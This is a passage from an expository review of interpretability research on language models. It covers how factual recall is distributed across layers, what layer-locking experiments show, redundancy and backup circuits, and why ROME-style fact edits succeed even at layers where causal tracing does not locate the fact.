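In the paper's interpretation, one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. A negative cosine shows that a layer's contribution, measured on its own, can overstate how much of it reaches the later layers, but it doesn't by itself show that the removed features were a poor fit. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so results from GPT-2 may underestimate the problem in newer models.

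### A minimal set of layers for one fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers must process an entity's name before the model can state a fact about it. For example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The paper looks for a set of layers that is sufficient to produce this answer, but no longer sufficient if any layer is removed.

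The method uses two operations on the states at the entity's tokens. "Locking" a layer means copying the entity's states after that layer into all higher layers, so that they are not processed further. "Isolating" a set of layers means passing the entity only through those layers, with each taking the previous one's output. The layers in between process a different entity, Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, so later tokens that take information from a skipped layer get information about Gates.

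The search for the Merkel example proceeds as follows:

1. Lock each layer in turn, from the lowest upwards, until the model answers "German". This happens at layer 9, so the entity needs no processing above it.
2. Pass Merkel's embedding directly into the highest layer that still allows the right answer. Starting at layer 5 produces the Gates answer, but starting at layer 4 produces "German".
3. Take the output of layer 4 and again look for the largest possible jump. This leads to layer 8, skipping layers 5 to 7.
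4. Continue until locking the latest layer gives the right answer or the search reaches the limit from the first step.

Hochman and colleagues looked for an alternative set by repeating the search and allowing it to continue beyond that limit. They used 2,000 prompts for each model, all with one-token answers that the model normally got right. The table shows averages for the two models. Length includes the embedding, and "primary" refers to the first search.

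| | Llama 3.1 8B, primary | Llama 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, primary | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer in the set | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Length of the set | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Final state alone fails | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

The entity's processing finishes early, after about a seventh of Llama's 32 layers and a quarter of Qwen's 36. The fact itself usually needs several layers. For 80 percent of facts in Llama and 83 percent in Qwen, a second search found a different set of layers that also worked.

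The paper describes the sets as non-contiguous, which fits the alternative sets and Qwen's primary sets better than Llama's primary sets. In Qwen, 79 percent of the primary sets skipped at least one layer, compared with 33 percent in Llama, where most primary sets are an unbroken run of early layers.

The last row of the table shows how often the model failed when it received only the set's final entity state, while the lower layers contained information about the other entity. Even after the entity's processing is complete, later tokens often still need information from lower layers at the entity's position. In about 15 percent of the sets, they needed the correct entity's information from the first layer.

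For about a third of prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues found at least one more working set by combining the beginning of a primary set with the end of an alternative one. Their search doesn't try every combination, so they probably missed others. It also checks only whether the right token ranks first, so it would count a layer as unnecessary if that layer raises the token's probability but isn't needed to put it first.

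### Are the alternative sets used in normal runs?

An alternative set shows what a model's deeper layers can do with an unusual input. Layer 12 normally receives a state that all the lower layers have processed, but in the second search it may receive one that has passed through only a few of them. It may then extract the fact, even though this isn't necessary in a normal run.

The locking results suggest that the deeper layers are usually redundant at the entity's position. In an otherwise normal run of Llama, the entity's states could stay fixed from layer 4.6 onward, on average, without changing the answer. The deeper layers may still raise the answer's logit even when they don't change the answer. A more sensitive test would remove the fact-related part of their contributions from a normal run and measure the change in the logit.

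Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use these layers to process entities in normal runs, and that the alternatives may be leftovers from training. The depth of the alternatives depends on the experiment. When the skipped layers received a copy of the correct entity's earlier state instead of another entity's states, the average last layer moved from 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen. The sets' lengths changed much less. The search evidently finds a real ability, but the alternative set's location depends partly on how the search works.

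Some backup components also contribute to predictions in normal runs. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the backup name-copying heads copy names in other texts even when no heads have been removed. This doesn't show that they do so in the sentence where researchers found them by removing the main heads. Similarly, an alternative set of components for predicting Merkel's mother tongue may contribute to other predictions without contributing to that one in a normal run.

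### Locating a fact and editing it

Redundancy may also help explain a puzzle about editing models. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME, their method for replacing a fact by changing one matrix in one feed-forward sublayer. For example, ROME can make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME normally edits layer 6.

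Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether an edit works better where tracing locates the particular fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they traced feed-forward outputs in groups of five layers and tried edits at nine different layers. They measured an edit's success by how far it raised the probability P of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

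```
rewrite score = [ P(after the edit) - P(before) ] / [ 1 - P(before) ]
```

Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were no easier to replace there, which suggests that a fact's location matters little for editing. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

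These figures exaggerate how informative the choice of layer is. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The failure at the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 percent. That failure is expected given the architecture, because ROME's edit is meant to change the model's state at the subject's position, and nothing the last feed-forward sublayer adds there can reach the prediction.

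The main finding doesn't depend on ROME, though. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy version of the subject, the same kind of input that tracing uses.

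### Why edits work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Editing a layer that doesn't store the fact can then override what the model retrieves from the layers that do. The residual stream makes this plausible, since the edited layer only has to add enough in favour of the new answer to outweigh the old one. Hase and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because later layers should depend on receiving the right information at the right depth.

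Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in processing the entity, even if the fact is not stored there. They didn't test any edits. ROME's success in GPT-J's upper layers is also harder to explain this way than by overriding, because the entity should need no further processing in those layers if GPT-J resembles Llama and Qwen.

Some evidence suggests that an edited fact takes a different route through the layers from a normal one. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". Under the logit lens, a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. The paper describes this as 15 layers earlier, but the gap between the two first-place rankings is 18 layers. This is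 only one example, and a token's ranking first at an early layer doesn't show that the model's output is already determined there.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that the original facts remain encoded in a model after editing, and attributes their suppression to excessive attention in the edited model. The researchers trained a mask on a small set of edits to switch off selected weights, and it recovered original facts not used in its training. This suggests that edits often suppress a fact instead of replacing it, so an edit can succeed without acting where the original fact is stored.

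An edit can also change the direct answer without making the new fact available for further reasoning. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new fact correctly in 61.5 percent of cases, but correctly answered only 12.5 percent of questions that combined it with another fact. The paper argues that ROME changes the stored fact but not how the model passes it on. GPT-2 XL may be poor at such questions even without an edit, but the paper's own method, which edits a circuit instead of one chosen layer, improved both scores and reduced the gap between them from 49 to about 25 percentage points.

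Finer localisation may also reduce side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) chose individual neurons to edit and reported better results than earlier methods based on causal tracing, which often changed similar but unrelated facts. So the results of Hase and colleagues show that this form of tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, but they leave open whether other localisation methods can improve editing.

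A successful edit is also weak evidence that researchers have found the right location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. With a simple intervention, those heads looked very different from random ones. But when the researchers optimised the intervention separately for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked just as well. A flexible enough edit can apparently produce the desired behaviour from many places.

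### Is localisation the wrong question?

Different methods can place the same kind of knowledge in different parts of a model. Causal tracing emphasises the subject's last token and the middle layers. *SCAN* (2026) used an attribution method on 1,000 factual prompts and found about half of the important components at the last token, with peaks in shallow and in middle-to-deep layers. If a fact's location depends this much on the method, it may not be a property of the model alone, and one response is to give up on localisation.

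The methods measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Tracing measures which restored state brings back an answer after the subject is damaged. Locking measures when the entity needs no more processing, and removing a component measures what the rest of the model cannot replace. Similarly, Hase and colleagues still consider tracing informative about which states contain a fact, but treat where best to change it as a separate question.

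It therefore seems more reasonable to keep the question and make it more specific. "After which layer can Merkel's states stay fixed without changing the answer to this prompt?" has a definite answer, layer 9 in the example, and researchers can repeat the test and check whether the answer holds for other wordings. "Which layer stores Merkel's mother tongue?" presupposes that a single layer does, which the experiments give little reason to believe. A claim that a set of layers is sufficient also needs a contrast, such as Merkel and Gates, because the result depends on what the other layers contain.

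Such tests are still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda argue that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so those should still stand out when researchers remove them. Moderately important components may be misclassified, especially if some have better backups than others. Researchers can reduce the distortion by holding the final normalisation constant and by not replacing a component's output with zeros.

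Showing that a set of layers is sufficient is much easier than showing that it is the only sufficient set. One successful run can establish sufficiency for a prompt, but ruling out every alternative in a 32-layer model would mean testing about 4.3 billion combinations of layers for each prompt, and more if individual heads or neurons were included.
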